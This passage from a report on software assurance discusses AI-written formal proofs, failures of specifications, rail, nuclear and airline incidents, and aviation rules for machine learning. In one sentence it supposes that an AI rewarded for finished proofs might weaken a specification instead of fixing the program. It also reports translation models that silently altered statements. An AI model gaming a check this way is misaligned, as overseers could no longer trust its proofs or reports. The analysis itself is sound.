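A much larger demonstration came on 22 October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use).

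The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests. A fuzz test feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and waits for it to crash. Anthropic and Theorem turned this into something they could prove:

1. They took an existing fuzz test and compiled it, together with the library, for RISC-V processors.
2. They expressed the test's expected result as a mathematical property. For any input below 64 megabytes, the program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.
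3. Claude wrote a proof in the language Rocq, and Rocq's kernel, the small program that has to be trusted, checked it.
4. Where Claude found a bug, it patched the code so that the property would hold.

Each proof covers every possible input of that size, of which there are more than 2^500,000,000. Claude found hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. One, in the libexpat library, caused writes past the end of a block of memory on certain inputs.

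Claude's proofs took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). That is very fast, but it is weak evidence of what the computing cost. OpenNET and Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, both put the total at about 180 million lines of proof. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, says a billion. The lower total fits better with OpenNET's figure of about 600,000 lines per program, because 239 programs of that length would make 143 million lines.

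These proofs are therefore typically longer than the proof of seL4, but they establish much less. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does everything its specification requires. Most of Claude's proofs show only that a program doesn't crash, so an image library that turned every photograph black could still pass. The proofs also assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux. They cover 239 entry points in the libraries and do not rule out other bugs. Claude did not find proofs for some targets.

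Even so, the project overcame several of the obstacles in the table. Claude replaced much of the scarce expertise. The project worked on compiled programs, so nobody had to rewrite the libraries in a special language. In 2017 Fisher and colleagues had advised against verifying existing code, because it is harder than developing the code and its proof together.

The project did not test in the same way how much work software changes create. Each proof covers one compiled version of a library, and the next release will need a new or repaired proof. AI may reduce that work enough to keep up with monthly releases, but showing this would require maintaining the proofs for a year or two while developers keep changing the libraries.

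Other groups have had related results. On 30 October, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering everything one Linux program does when run on an x86 processor. Such processors are much more common than RISC-V ones but harder to describe mathematically. The security companies Zellic and V12 produced it by combining AI models with guidance from human experts. *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes work on Binder, a driver in the Linux kernel. Binder is commodity software, as ordinary as Anthropic's libraries.

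kirancodes tested how well a proof holds up in practice by having Claude attack lean-zip, a verified library for compressed files, without telling it that the library was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzz tests in parallel overnight. jmason (2026), in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, quotes the result that 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the library's own code. Claude did find two bugs but, as with CompCert, they were in code that the proofs didn't cover. One was in the runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need to run.

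These were mostly demonstrations by companies that develop AI or sell verification, and ordinary developers may be slower to follow. In *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language*, Hansen (2026) argues that even perfect proof-writing AI will achieve little unless the engineers who build everyday applications know about it and understand what it proves. Cryptography suggests a partial exception, because developers can use a verified library without understanding the proof, though they still have to choose it. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor attributes the rarity of verified code to cost, missing tools and the failure to adopt it.

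### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker cannot catch a wrong specification, and Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a 2026 paper by Cornish and colleagues. The researchers gave an AI system a deliberately false claim to translate into Lean:

If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51.

The correct answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The AI's translation specified that x was a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). But no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. All the specialised translation models that the researchers tested made silent changes of this kind, and the ones best at translating true statements made the most.

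If a specification for a braking system accidentally assumes a speed below zero, a proof that the train always stops in time is valid but worthless, because it doesn't cover a train moving forward. An AI rewarded for finished proofs even has an incentive to weaken the specification instead of fixing the program.

Studies that Tolmach and Klaus cite suggest that such errors were common in 2026:

- One AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. The checker accepted the form of 89.5% of its statements, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. About a third of the accepted statements were therefore wrong.
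- AI models wrote specifications of existing systems that were almost perfect in form but matched the real code only about 46% of the time. When researchers asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd keeps its servers in agreement, it essentially reproduced the appendix of a well-known paper on the general method.
- Other AI-written specifications accepted wrong results or rejected correct ones. AI reviewers missed a quarter of these failures.

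Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, so they have an interest in showing that specifications are hard, but the figures come from other research groups. The figures may go out of date quickly as models improve, but better models would not remove the need to find out what people want.

The successful projects mostly avoided this problem by borrowing a specification. Anthropic and Theorem took theirs from fuzz tests. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard for its format. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, the task was to translate 1,276 items from one proof language to another. Each translation only had to match its original, so a tool could generate the specifications. Theorem estimated that people would have needed two and a half years of work to verify the translations.

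Borrowing a specification is harder when the original is not mathematically precise. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. The researchers ran 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining differences were known exceptions. The tests were still necessary because the proof could not show that the formal description was accurate.

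If proofs become inexpensive, they are likely to spread first to programs that must not crash, must follow a published format or must behave like an existing program. A general-purpose AI assistant that answers medical questions or manages a company's accounts has no published standard, so someone would have to write its safety specification before even the best proof-writing AI could begin proving it safe.

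## When ordinary software stops a critical service

Ordinary software can remove a protection in the critical tier, so that a train approaches a crossing too fast or an operator can no longer see the reactor's status. It can also stop the service while the critical software stays safe, because trains and aircraft also depend on uncertified programs. Partitions, one-way links and monitors are mostly meant to preserve these protections, and do much less to keep a service running.

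| Case | Component that failed | Assurance level | What people lost | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian Coast line, 2017 | Program that reloads temporary speed limits | SIL 2 | Speed limits at seven level crossings | Nearly 11 hours before anyone noticed |
| Davis-Besse nuclear plant, 2003 | Display of the main safety readings | Not safety-related | Operators' usual view of the reactor | 4 hours 50 minutes |
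| Danish railways, 2022 | Train drivers' app | None reported | Train services | Several hours, or until the next day for long-distance trains |
| Airlines, July 2024 | CrowdStrike's security software | None | Flights | Five days at Delta |
| European airports, September 2025 | Shared check-in software | None | Flights | Several days |

### Missing speed limits on the Cambrian Coast line

The Cambrian lines in Wales have used signalling in the driver's cab since 2011. A computer called the radio block centre, designed to SIL 4, sends each train its permission to proceed and the speed limits ahead. In October 2017 the lines had seven temporary speed limits, all at level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming.

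Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) investigated how those limits disappeared. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) gives this sequence:

1. Just after 23:00 on 19 October, a train requested a stretch of track that it had already released and that now belonged to another train. The radio block centre restarted itself, which was its designed response to such a conflict.
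2. The restart erased the temporary limits, because the radio block centre kept them in memory that loses its contents in a restart. It kept permanent limits in a different kind of memory, and those survived.
3. A separate system called GEST should have sent the temporary limits back. Part of its program had stopped, probably because of a corrupted entry in its commercial database.
4. The same part of the program updated the signallers' display. The display therefore kept its old picture, in which green flags marked all seven limits as loaded.
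5. The signallers had to compare the display with a printed list before they let trains run again. Everything on the display matched.

The next morning, three trains ran over the line and none of their drivers reported a problem. The fourth went through a 30 km/h limit at 80 km/h, and its driver reported a fault with the cab display. Nobody was hurt, but at that speed a person who should have had ten seconds to get across the line would have had less than four. Staff ran trains on spoken and written instructions until they restored normal working at 15:50.

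GEST was designed only to SIL 2, and its designers relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference. Suppose GEST failed dangerously once in a million hours, the most that SIL 2 allows, and the signallers missed one error in 100. The combined rate would be

10^-6 × 10^-2 = 10^-8 per hour

which is just within SIL 4. But this multiplication is valid only if the display stays correct when the upload fails. On the Cambrian line one fault spoiled both, so even perfectly careful signallers would have missed the error. The rate would then be 10^-6, as if nobody had checked.

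Several people had a chance to notice this weakness. The safety requirements included a rule that the display must always agree with the radio block centre, but none required the display to have its own path for the data. Automatic checks confirmed every half-second that the links between the computers worked, but nothing checked the part of the program between those links. When that part failed in laboratory tests, an error message appeared on a screen in an equipment room where nobody normally works.

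The independent assessor asked for evidence that someone had fully assessed GEST. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, sent a review by the French railway SNCF, which was buying a related system, and the assessor accepted it. The French project later moved its temporary limits into permanent memory, mainly to spare its track staff from checking them after every restart. The change also removed the hazard. Ansaldo did not make the same change in Wales because it thought the signallers' check was enough.

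The evidence points more to how the components were connected than to the commercial database itself. A lower-grade component fed a higher-grade one, and the check between them depended on the component it was supposed to check. RAIB could not confirm that the database was corrupted, because staff deleted its contents while restoring the service. And GEST had a safety integrity level, so it did not belong to the commodity tier. Simon French, the chief inspector of rail accidents, warned in a statement published by RAIB that it can be hard to know how an off-the-shelf "black box" works or might fail.

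At first, staff re-entered the limits by hand after every restart and sent a test train to check them. They later replaced the test train with a second restart and a check against a separate data recorder. Since May 2022 the radio block centre has kept the temporary limits in permanent memory, to SIL 4. Stewart (2024), in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, says the case for the new software rests mainly on compliance with development standards, because tests cannot guarantee how software will behave. But the original project had used earlier editions of the same standards. The stronger reason for confidence is that the new design no longer needs GEST to reload the limits.

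### A worm at Davis-Besse

On 25 January 2003 a worm called Slammer reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and this one spread through Microsoft's SQL Server database software. NRC's *Potential Vulnerability of Plant Computer Network to Worm Infection* (2003) describes its route. The owner's firewall blocked the type of message the worm used, but a consultant's data line connected to the office network behind the firewall. From the office network the worm spread to the plant's network, which it soon flooded with traffic.

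At 16:50 the operators lost the Safety Parameter Display System, which gathers the most important readings in one place. By 17:13 they had also lost the plant process computer, which stayed down for more than six hours. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers did not know about it.

The worm did not affect the control and protection systems, and the display had an analogue backup that kept working, according to OODA Loop (2003). By luck, the reactor also contained no fuel. It had been shut down since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the steel cap of the reactor vessel. The separate protection system and the analogue backup would have helped a running plant too.

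The NRC said that neither computer affected the plant's safety. But an NRC spokesman told CBS News that operators used them to follow pressure and temperature during accidents. In a letter to the NRC's chairman, Congressman Markey (2003) suggested that the display existed because monitoring equipment had failed in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. He added that future worms "will not be polite enough to attack only defueled plants".

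Markey's objection has some merit. The protection system can shut a reactor down without the display, but operators then have to manage the cooling, and they do that better with good information. The backup would have given them readings, but using it would have added work at a bad moment. Calling the display "not safety-related" was defensible only because that backup existed.

The plant put a firewall between its own network and the office network, listed every outside connection, and set up a procedure for installing patches. In its notice, the NRC only advised other plants to consider similar steps. In 2009 it issued a rule requiring every plant to have a cybersecurity programme.

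### Trains and flights that stopped

On 19 August 2006, heavy traffic on an internal network at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama disabled the controllers of both recirculation pumps, which move water through the reactor core (NRC, 2007). The pumps were not safety-related, and every safety system worked. But the operators shut the reactor down by hand from 40% power, which stopped its electricity production. The plant then installed firewalls to protect the controllers, although nobody conclusively established where the traffic had come from.

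Denmark's railways stopped in a similar way on 29 October 2022. Criminals had broken into a test environment at Supeo, a software supplier to the train operator DSB, according to Euronews (2022). Supeo responded by shutting down its servers. According to Kovacs in *Cyberattack Causes Trains to Stop in Denmark*, this disabled an app that gave drivers speed limits and information about work on the track, so they had to stop.

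IRJ's *Rail's digital vulnerabilities worry cyber experts* (2023) reports that local trains started again at 13:00 and long-distance services recovered the next day. DK Nyt's *Statslige it-systemer skal sikres bedre mod hackerangreb* says that all of DSB's trains on Zealand, the island that includes Copenhagen, stood still for hours, but the national auditors at Rigsrevisionen (2024) mention only the S-trains, Copenhagen's suburban network. DK Nyt also blames a fault in the emergency procedure. If that is right, a working fallback might have kept trains moving despite the app's failure.

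The Danish and Welsh drivers had lost the same kind of information. The Danish drivers stopped because they knew it was missing, while the Welsh drivers kept going because their screens still worked but showed the wrong speed limits. The Danish app, which had no reported assurance level, failed more safely than the Welsh SIL 2 system because its failure was obvious.

None of these accounts describes a change DSB made to the app. That December, the European Union published rules that extended cybersecurity duties to railway suppliers, but it had begun preparing them before the attack.

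A much larger stoppage began on 19 July 2024, when the American company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which monitors computers for signs of an attack. The update required Falcon to compare 21 values, but Falcon supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's tests had accepted anything in the last position, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value until the update reached customers. Because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed when Falcon read beyond the end of its data.

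CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, about 8.5 million computers had crashed. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so someone had to repair them individually. Airlines lost computers they used to check in passengers and assign crews. Delta had the most trouble rescheduling its crews. It cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million. Flight-control computers do not run Falcon, and aircraft in the air could land normally.

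CrowdStrike added a check for missing values, began releasing such updates in stages, and gave customers more control over when to install them. If CrowdStrike had first sent the faulty update to 1% of the affected computers and noticed the problem just as quickly, about 85,000 computers would have crashed.

Davis-Besse was harmed by a patch that arrived too late, while the airlines were harmed by an update that reached everyone at once. Neither a plant nor an airline can avoid both problems by never updating or by always updating immediately. The choice is especially hard for railways because changes to approved equipment may need new safety evidence. IRJ reports that Unife, the European rail suppliers' association, asked the EU to exempt railways from a proposed law that would require manufacturers to fix security flaws for five years. Unife argued that the law would duplicate existing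 certification and did not suit equipment designed to last more than 30 years.

In September 2025 a ransomware attack disabled MUSE, software that lets airlines share check-in desks and boarding gates. Staff at Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin airports had to check in many passengers by hand, and Brussels cancelled about half of its departures on the Monday after the attack. MUSE's maker, Collins Aerospace, spent several days restoring the service with updated software. Collins also makes certified cockpit displays, which belong to the critical tier, but that experience did not protect MUSE, a commodity-tier product.

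### What grading by physical harm leaves out

A hazard analysis would give the check-in software no safety level, and as an assessment of safety that would be correct, because a passenger stuck in a terminal is in little danger. The general railway standard, EN 50126, covers reliability and availability as well as safety, but a program's safety integrity level depends only on its dangerous failures.

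Giving such programs a higher safety level would not necessarily keep services running. In November 2024, a synchronisation fault in Denmark's own digital signalling delayed and cancelled trains across much of Jutland, according to *Cybertruslen mod transportsektoren* (2025), a threat assessment by the Danish civil protection agency, SAMSIK. On the Cambrian lines, software failures in the SIL 4 radio block centre disrupted trains more than three times as often as its reliability target allowed. Most of those failures were safe because the radio block centre did not let a train proceed. Better safety can therefore mean more stoppages. A printed copy of the speed limits or a second supplier may do more to keep trains running than certification to a higher safety level.

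Shared suppliers are harder to deal with because a hazard analysis usually examines one aircraft, plant or line at a time. Suppose ten airlines each lose their check-in systems on one day in 1,000, and a tenth of those failures come from a supplier that all ten use. All ten will fail together on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. This is a common-cause failure like those in reactor protection, except that no regulator reviews the ten airlines as a single system. Passengers also can't book with another of the ten airlines, as they usually would when one fails.

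The grades also depend on assumptions about how people will use a display. Train drivers on the Cambrian lines were supposed to read about temporary speed limits in a weekly notice and report any that were missing from their screens. Three of the four drivers did not. RAIB thought drivers' reliance on the screen might override what they remembered from the notice. The signallers also had good reason to trust their display. The radio block centre was restarting 10 to 12 times a year, so the green flags had probably been right dozens of times. Boeing made a similar mistake in its assumption about pilots and MCAS.

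People rely more on a display as it proves reliable, which makes its rare failures more dangerous. A hazard analysis done before anyone has used the display can easily underestimate this danger. The analysts could repeat it after a few years of service and ask whether anyone still consults the printed notice.

### When stopping is the safe response

A safety engineer could count most of these stoppages as successes. The Danish drivers lacked information they needed, so they stopped, and nobody was hurt. The operators at Browns Ferry shut down a reactor that had lost its pumps. SAMSIK notes that in the great majority of ransomware stoppages, the victims halt operations themselves to keep the attack from spreading. One exception was the port of Nagoya in Japan, where ransomware locked supporting computers in 2023 and the container terminals could not operate for two days.

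The reply is convincing when people know that something has failed, can stop safely, and can wait. These conditions held for the Danish trains and for the aircraft that CrowdStrike's update grounded. They did not hold for the hospitals that postponed operations because of the update, or for the American emergency call centres that had trouble answering calls. A stopped service is a hazard to a patient who needs treatment, so a grade based on physical harm should count it. If the analysts gave such software no grade, they applied the method badly or never applied it.

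The restart also has to be safe. When the radio block centre on the Cambrian lines detected a conflict, it stopped issuing permissions and restarted, as designed, but the restart erased the speed limits. GEST could fail at each restart, so preventing unnecessary stops improved safety as well as convenience. Hitachi, which had taken over Ansaldo, removed the cause of this type of restart in a software update in March 2019.

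Sometimes a railway keeps running with a known fault in its critical software. In March 2026 the Danish rail authority found an error in the signalling of Copenhagen's S-trains that could make two trains collide. Banedanmark's *Supplerende Sikkerhedsbestemmelse 2026-306* (2026) introduced three stricter operating rules, valid until the end of the year, to make a collision less likely. Closing the lines until engineers fixed the error would have removed that risk, but a city cannot easily do without its suburban trains for months.

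## How the three industries treat machine learning

European aviation guidance accepts machine learning in level C and D software but not in software whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. American regulators are starting with level D. The nuclear and railway industries have so far found uses for machine learning mainly outside their safety systems.

### Why full code coverage can tell an assessor nothing

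DO-178C relies on tracing each requirement to code and on tests that reach every branch. Neither method works well for a neural network, which is a long series of simple sums. Its behaviour depends on the numbers in those sums, called weights, which a training program adjusts until the network's outputs match a large set of examples. Even a small collision-avoidance network can have 21,000 weights, and no engineer can say which requirement a particular weight serves.

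Coverage is no more helpful. A single test can exercise all of a network's code, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out. Suppose a network should warn a pilot when another aircraft is less than 5 kilometres away. From the distance d it calculates two intermediate values, h1 and h2, and then a score. The program gives a warning if the score is above zero. Training might produce either of these networks:

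- Network 1: h1 = max(0, 5 − d), h2 = max(0, d − 5), score = h1 − h2
- Network 2: h1 = max(0, d − 1), h2 = max(0, d − 3), score = h1 − 2 × h2

Both run on the same code, and only the numbers differ.

| Distance | Correct result | Score of network 1 | Score of network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | Warning | 3 | 1 |
| 8 km | No warning | −3 | −3 |
| 0.5 km | Warning | 4.5 | 0 |

The tests at 2 and 8 kilometres run every statement and produce both outcomes of every decision, so they satisfy even MC/DC, the criterion for level A. Both networks pass, but network 2 gives no warning when the other aircraft is within 1 kilometre, when the pilot needs it most. In ordinary software, a programmer would have had to write a rule that turned the warning off, and a reviewer could have found that rule.

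The fault could easily come from the training data. The two networks give the same result at every distance above 1 kilometre, so if the examples include no closer encounters, nothing in them favours network 1. An assessor has to look for gaps in the data as well as errors in the code. A tester would probably think to try half a kilometre here, but a network that reads camera images has thousands of inputs, and the gaps in its training data are much harder to guess.

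### What aviation regulators accept

EASA (2026) sorts AI by how much authority it has. Level 0 systems collect and analyse information without a link to a decision. Level 1 systems assist a person, who makes the decisions. Level 2 systems can decide and act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human involvement. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E, so a Level 1 system could still need a high assurance level if bad advice could cause a crash.

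| Document | Status | Assurance levels | May the model learn in service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance since March 2024 | C and D, or only D for unsupervised learning | No |
| SAE and EUROCAE standard, ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | C and D in the first edition | Training comes before installation |
| FAA roadmap | Strategy from 2024 | No fixed limit, but starts with uses such as level D advice | Not in the first approvals |

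In Issue 2, EASA explains that it has little operating experience with machine learning and that there is no agreed way yet to meet some of the hardest objectives. It is stricter about unsupervised learning, in which the training examples come without correct answers. It also does not let developers reduce the assurance level of items within the machine-learning part of a system. This appears to rule out using a level C network with a level A monitor for a level A function, a combination that aviation guidelines otherwise support.

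The concept paper is not a regulation, but EASA applies its papers to individual projects through special conditions. Binding rules are still to come. In November 2025 EASA responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07), which cover systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

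EASA (2026) also released a draft Issue 3 of the concept paper in June, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, but it does not give permission to fly them.

SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, and its European counterpart EUROCAE are developing the joint standard through a committee formed in 2019. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication date. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, later listed the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The first edition stops at level C because the committee could not agree on guidance for levels A and B. A study of how reinforcement learning would fit is due in mid-2027.

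The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications before it writes general rules. Its roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and the first approvals are for the fixed kind. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA also thinks the draft joint standard focuses too much on how developers train a model and too little on the finished product. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the model, such as its expected error, how much a small change in the input alters the output, and whether the data covers all valid inputs.

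The example above supports the FAA's position. Even with perfect records of how network 2 was trained, nobody would find the missing warning without examining how the data or the finished network handled short distances.

### A neural network with a safety net

An engineer could avoid gaps by checking a network's answer in every situation it will face. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues did this for simplified collision-avoidance systems in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026).

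ACAS X is the intended successor to TCAS II, which tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft that comes too close. Its designers calculated a score for every possible piece of advice in every situation, and the system gives the advice with the highest score. The full set of scores takes up hundreds of gigabytes. A table for horizontal manoeuvres with about a 180th as many entries still needs at least 4 GiB of memory, but the latest versions of one common flight management computer have only 512 MB.

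A neural network can compress the table because it learns the overall pattern instead of storing each entry. But it gets some entries wrong, and wrong advice could turn one aircraft towards the other. The safety net is a second, smaller table of corrections:

1. The researchers train the network on the whole table. Developers normally keep some data back to test whether a network can handle new cases, but this table already contains every case, so memorising it is the aim.
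2. They run the network on every entry and compare its advice with the table's.
3. They store the correct advice for each entry the network gets wrong.
4. In flight, the program would round the situation to the nearest entry and look for it among the corrections. If it was there, the program would use the stored advice. Otherwise it would ask the network.

The study used two open-source systems, HCAS for turning and VCAS for climbing and descending. Each divides its work among several neural networks with 100 neurons per layer.

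| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Hidden layers in each | 3 | 5 |
| Situations checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Networks' advice correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The corrections therefore cover about 7,500 situations for HCAS and 810,000 for VCAS. Both systems would fit in 512 MB, and more compact storage could cut VCAS to an estimated 20 MiB. Each answer took less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, and ACAS X needs only about one answer a second. The researchers did not time the systems on aircraft hardware, but the margin is large.

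They checked every listed situation, rather than a sample, to show that the combined system gives the same advice as the original table. A worse network would need more corrections but would be equally accurate once it had them. The check does not test whether the table's advice is good, so if the table would steer two aircraft toward each other, the combined system would too.

The guarantee also covers only the listed situations. The original system interpolates between neighbouring entries, whereas the safety net rounds to one of them. HCAS has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can shift the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At a range of 50,000 feet, a shift of 4.5 degrees places the other aircraft about 3,900 feet to the side of its true position. An earlier study proved agreement over continuous ranges,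 but only for fixed speeds and for aircraft already at their closest point.

HCAS is also much simpler than the real system. Both aircraft always fly at about 118 knots (200 feet per second), while the full standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion situations, about 22,000 times as many as each HCAS network handles. They present their results as a demonstration of the method and warn against using them to predict the size of a certified system.

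The study also argues that the method satisfies several of EASA's objectives, including the requirement to verify the trained model against its specification. This argument is persuasive for the listed situations. But the study considers that wrong advice could be catastrophic, and Issue 2 excludes neural networks from functions that critical. The study is therefore better understood as evidence for relaxing that limit than as a way to get approval under it.

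The method also needs a finite table that already contains the right answers. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has about 10^24,082 possible versions, and nobody has a table of what each one shows. Safety nets can make a known set of answers small enough to fit on an aircraft, but they cannot be used to show that a camera will recognise a runway.

### Nuclear power and the railways

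The NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, in September 2024. It gives developers principles rather than requirements, and it does not set a maximum assurance level at which plants may use AI. Like EASA, the three regulators consider both how much authority an AI system has and what would happen if it failed.

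American nuclear rules would already make it difficult to use a model for a safety function if it learns while in service, because a plant has to evaluate every new software version of a dedicated product.

Nuclear methods suit a fixed network better than aviation's do in one respect. Developers of protection systems already use random tests to estimate how often software fails on demand, and these tests work regardless of how the program works internally. If a network responds correctly to 4,603 random demands in a row, an assessor can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, because 0.999^4,603 is about 0.01. The same approach would take about 4.6 billion failure-free hours to support aviation's limit of 10^-9 failures per hour.

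The calculation assumes that the simulated demands resemble real ones, so gaps in the data are a problem here too. Developers would also have to repeat the tests after retraining the network. And if all four channels of a protection system ran the same network, they would all make the same errors.

On the railways, the draft amendment to EN 50716 would leave the technical requirements unchanged, so a supplier that wanted to put a neural network in a level 4 interlocking would still have to meet requirements written for ordinary software. The supplier would have little reason to try, because engineers can already prove ordinary interlocking programs correct.

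Railways have a better reason to use machine learning for perception, since a driverless train on an open line would need to recognise people on the track. Adding such a system to a train that still has a driver could be fairly safe. A false alarm would cause an unnecessary stop, but if the system missed someone, the driver might still see them. Without a driver, the system would be the only protection, and if it missed someone, nothing would trigger the emergency brake.

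### Critics of the rules

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, worry that approval will be slow and that manufacturers may have to do much of the work twice to satisfy Europe and the United States separately. They think the cost could keep useful products off the market. They expect machine learning to help crews find casualties and avoid obstacles, and to detect failing parts earlier. If they are right, people could die because approval is slow, though they do not estimate how many. Their employers would benefit from faster approval, but their case for common rules does not depend on lowering the standard of evidence.

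*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) argues that AI regulation in general asks for too little. Laws such as the EU's AI Act require high-risk systems to be safe without stating an acceptable probability of failure or how to measure it. Levy and Perl want regulators to set a limit on that probability first, as aviation regulators do, and developers to show statistically that their systems meet it. This criticism applies less to aircraft, because aviation's failure limits remain in force. But the rules for neural networks still have a gap, because nobody has agreed how to derive a failure rate from evidence about training.

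The proposed tool, RoMA, makes many small random changes to an input and records how close the network comes to a wrong answer. It fits a bell curve to the results, rescaling them first if necessary, and uses the curve to estimate the chance of an error. On small collision-avoidance networks, its estimates were within 1% of exact calculations and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculations took hours. RoMA is useful because exact methods become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons.

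The tool cannot yet demonstrate that a system meets aviation's strictest limit. That limit, a probability of one in a billion, lies about six standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A sample of ordinary size contains no results that far out, so it cannot show whether the curve is accurate there. The tool also measures only random disturbances, not deliberate attacks or kinds of situations the developers forgot.

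Both criticisms have some merit, but the limit at level C seems reasonable while this gap remains. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year American project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. Publishing the joint standard sooner would help with levels C and D but would not supply the missing evidence for levels A and B.

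### Where machine learning is getting in

The products closest to approval, or already in use, mostly give people information.

| Use | Role | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Collins Aerospace's cruise-altitude recommendations | Advice to pilots | Level D; the FAA has approved a way to show compliance |
| Runway-overrun alerts | Advice to pilots | Among the first approvals expected from EASA |
| Detection of other aircraft | Perception | Expected to follow the runway alerts |
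| Document search at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California | Support for staff | Announced in November 2024; no safety function |
| Deutsche Bahn's suggestions for reducing delays on Stuttgart's suburban trains | Advice to dispatchers | In use; does not replace the signalling |

Collins chose its project to be easy to approve. A small neural network replaces a slower calculation of the best altitude, and the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation. The FAA held Collins to the usual requirements for level D. Their agreement sets an important precedent by establishing what evidence the network needs, but it does not show that airlines are flying with the network.

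Progress in Europe is harder to judge. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025, and Dubois named runway alerts and traffic detection as the likely candidates in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*. In September 2026, EASA's account of its AI work listed guidance, research and proposed rules, but no approved product. That month, its conference in Cologne featured a cockpit system that helps crews compare options, and the system's maker stressed that the pilot still decides.

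Human oversight provides less assurance than it seems to. Four pilots failed to notice an incorrect aircraft weight before an Emirates flight took off from Melbourne, and EASA acknowledges that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

Machine learning is therefore entering mainly through the commodity tier, though a few low-level certified components are beginning to use it. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) notes that retail and entertainment adopted AI widely because failures there are not catastrophic. The same reasoning favours using AI for document search rather than reactor protection. Monitors have so far done little to get neural networks into the critical tier. EASA does not appear to give developers credit for monitors at the highest levels, and a monitor for a perception system would need its own way to perceive the surroundings.

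Machine learning can also be used in engineering tools. EASA's 2026 paper suggests that an AI tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A neural network that writes a proof could meet that condition if a small, trusted program checks the proof, although people would still have to make sure the network had proved the right statement. The network could then contribute to level A software without running on the aircraft.

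## Does the precedent support confining verified AI to critical uses?

Aviation, nuclear power and the railways give fairly good evidence that a small market for verified AI could survive if regulation created the demand, but much weaker evidence that such a market would make the world safer. An uncertified seat-back screen is unlikely to hurt anyone unless it interferes with the certified systems around it, whereas a capable unverified AI might do great harm without interfering with any certified system.

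For the market to survive, three things have to be true:

1. People can list in advance the uses whose failure would be grave.
2. A regulator will require guarantees for those uses, or buyers will pay for them.
3. Engineers can specify and verify those functions and still get useful performance.

For it to make the world much safer, two more have to be true:

4. Unverified systems outside the market cannot defeat the guarantees or get around them.
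5. Enough of the harm that people want to prevent arises in the listed uses.

Dalrymple and colleagues cite aircraft and nuclear plants to argue that developers should demonstrate the safety of any AI above some threshold of risk or capability, whatever its use. A general-purpose model that could help someone build a weapon might cross that threshold even if most customers used it to write emails. A requirement limited to critical uses would not cover that model. Aviation grades software by its function on the aircraft, so it is a better precedent for confining verified AI to critical uses than for a threshold based on capability.

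### Listing the dangerous uses

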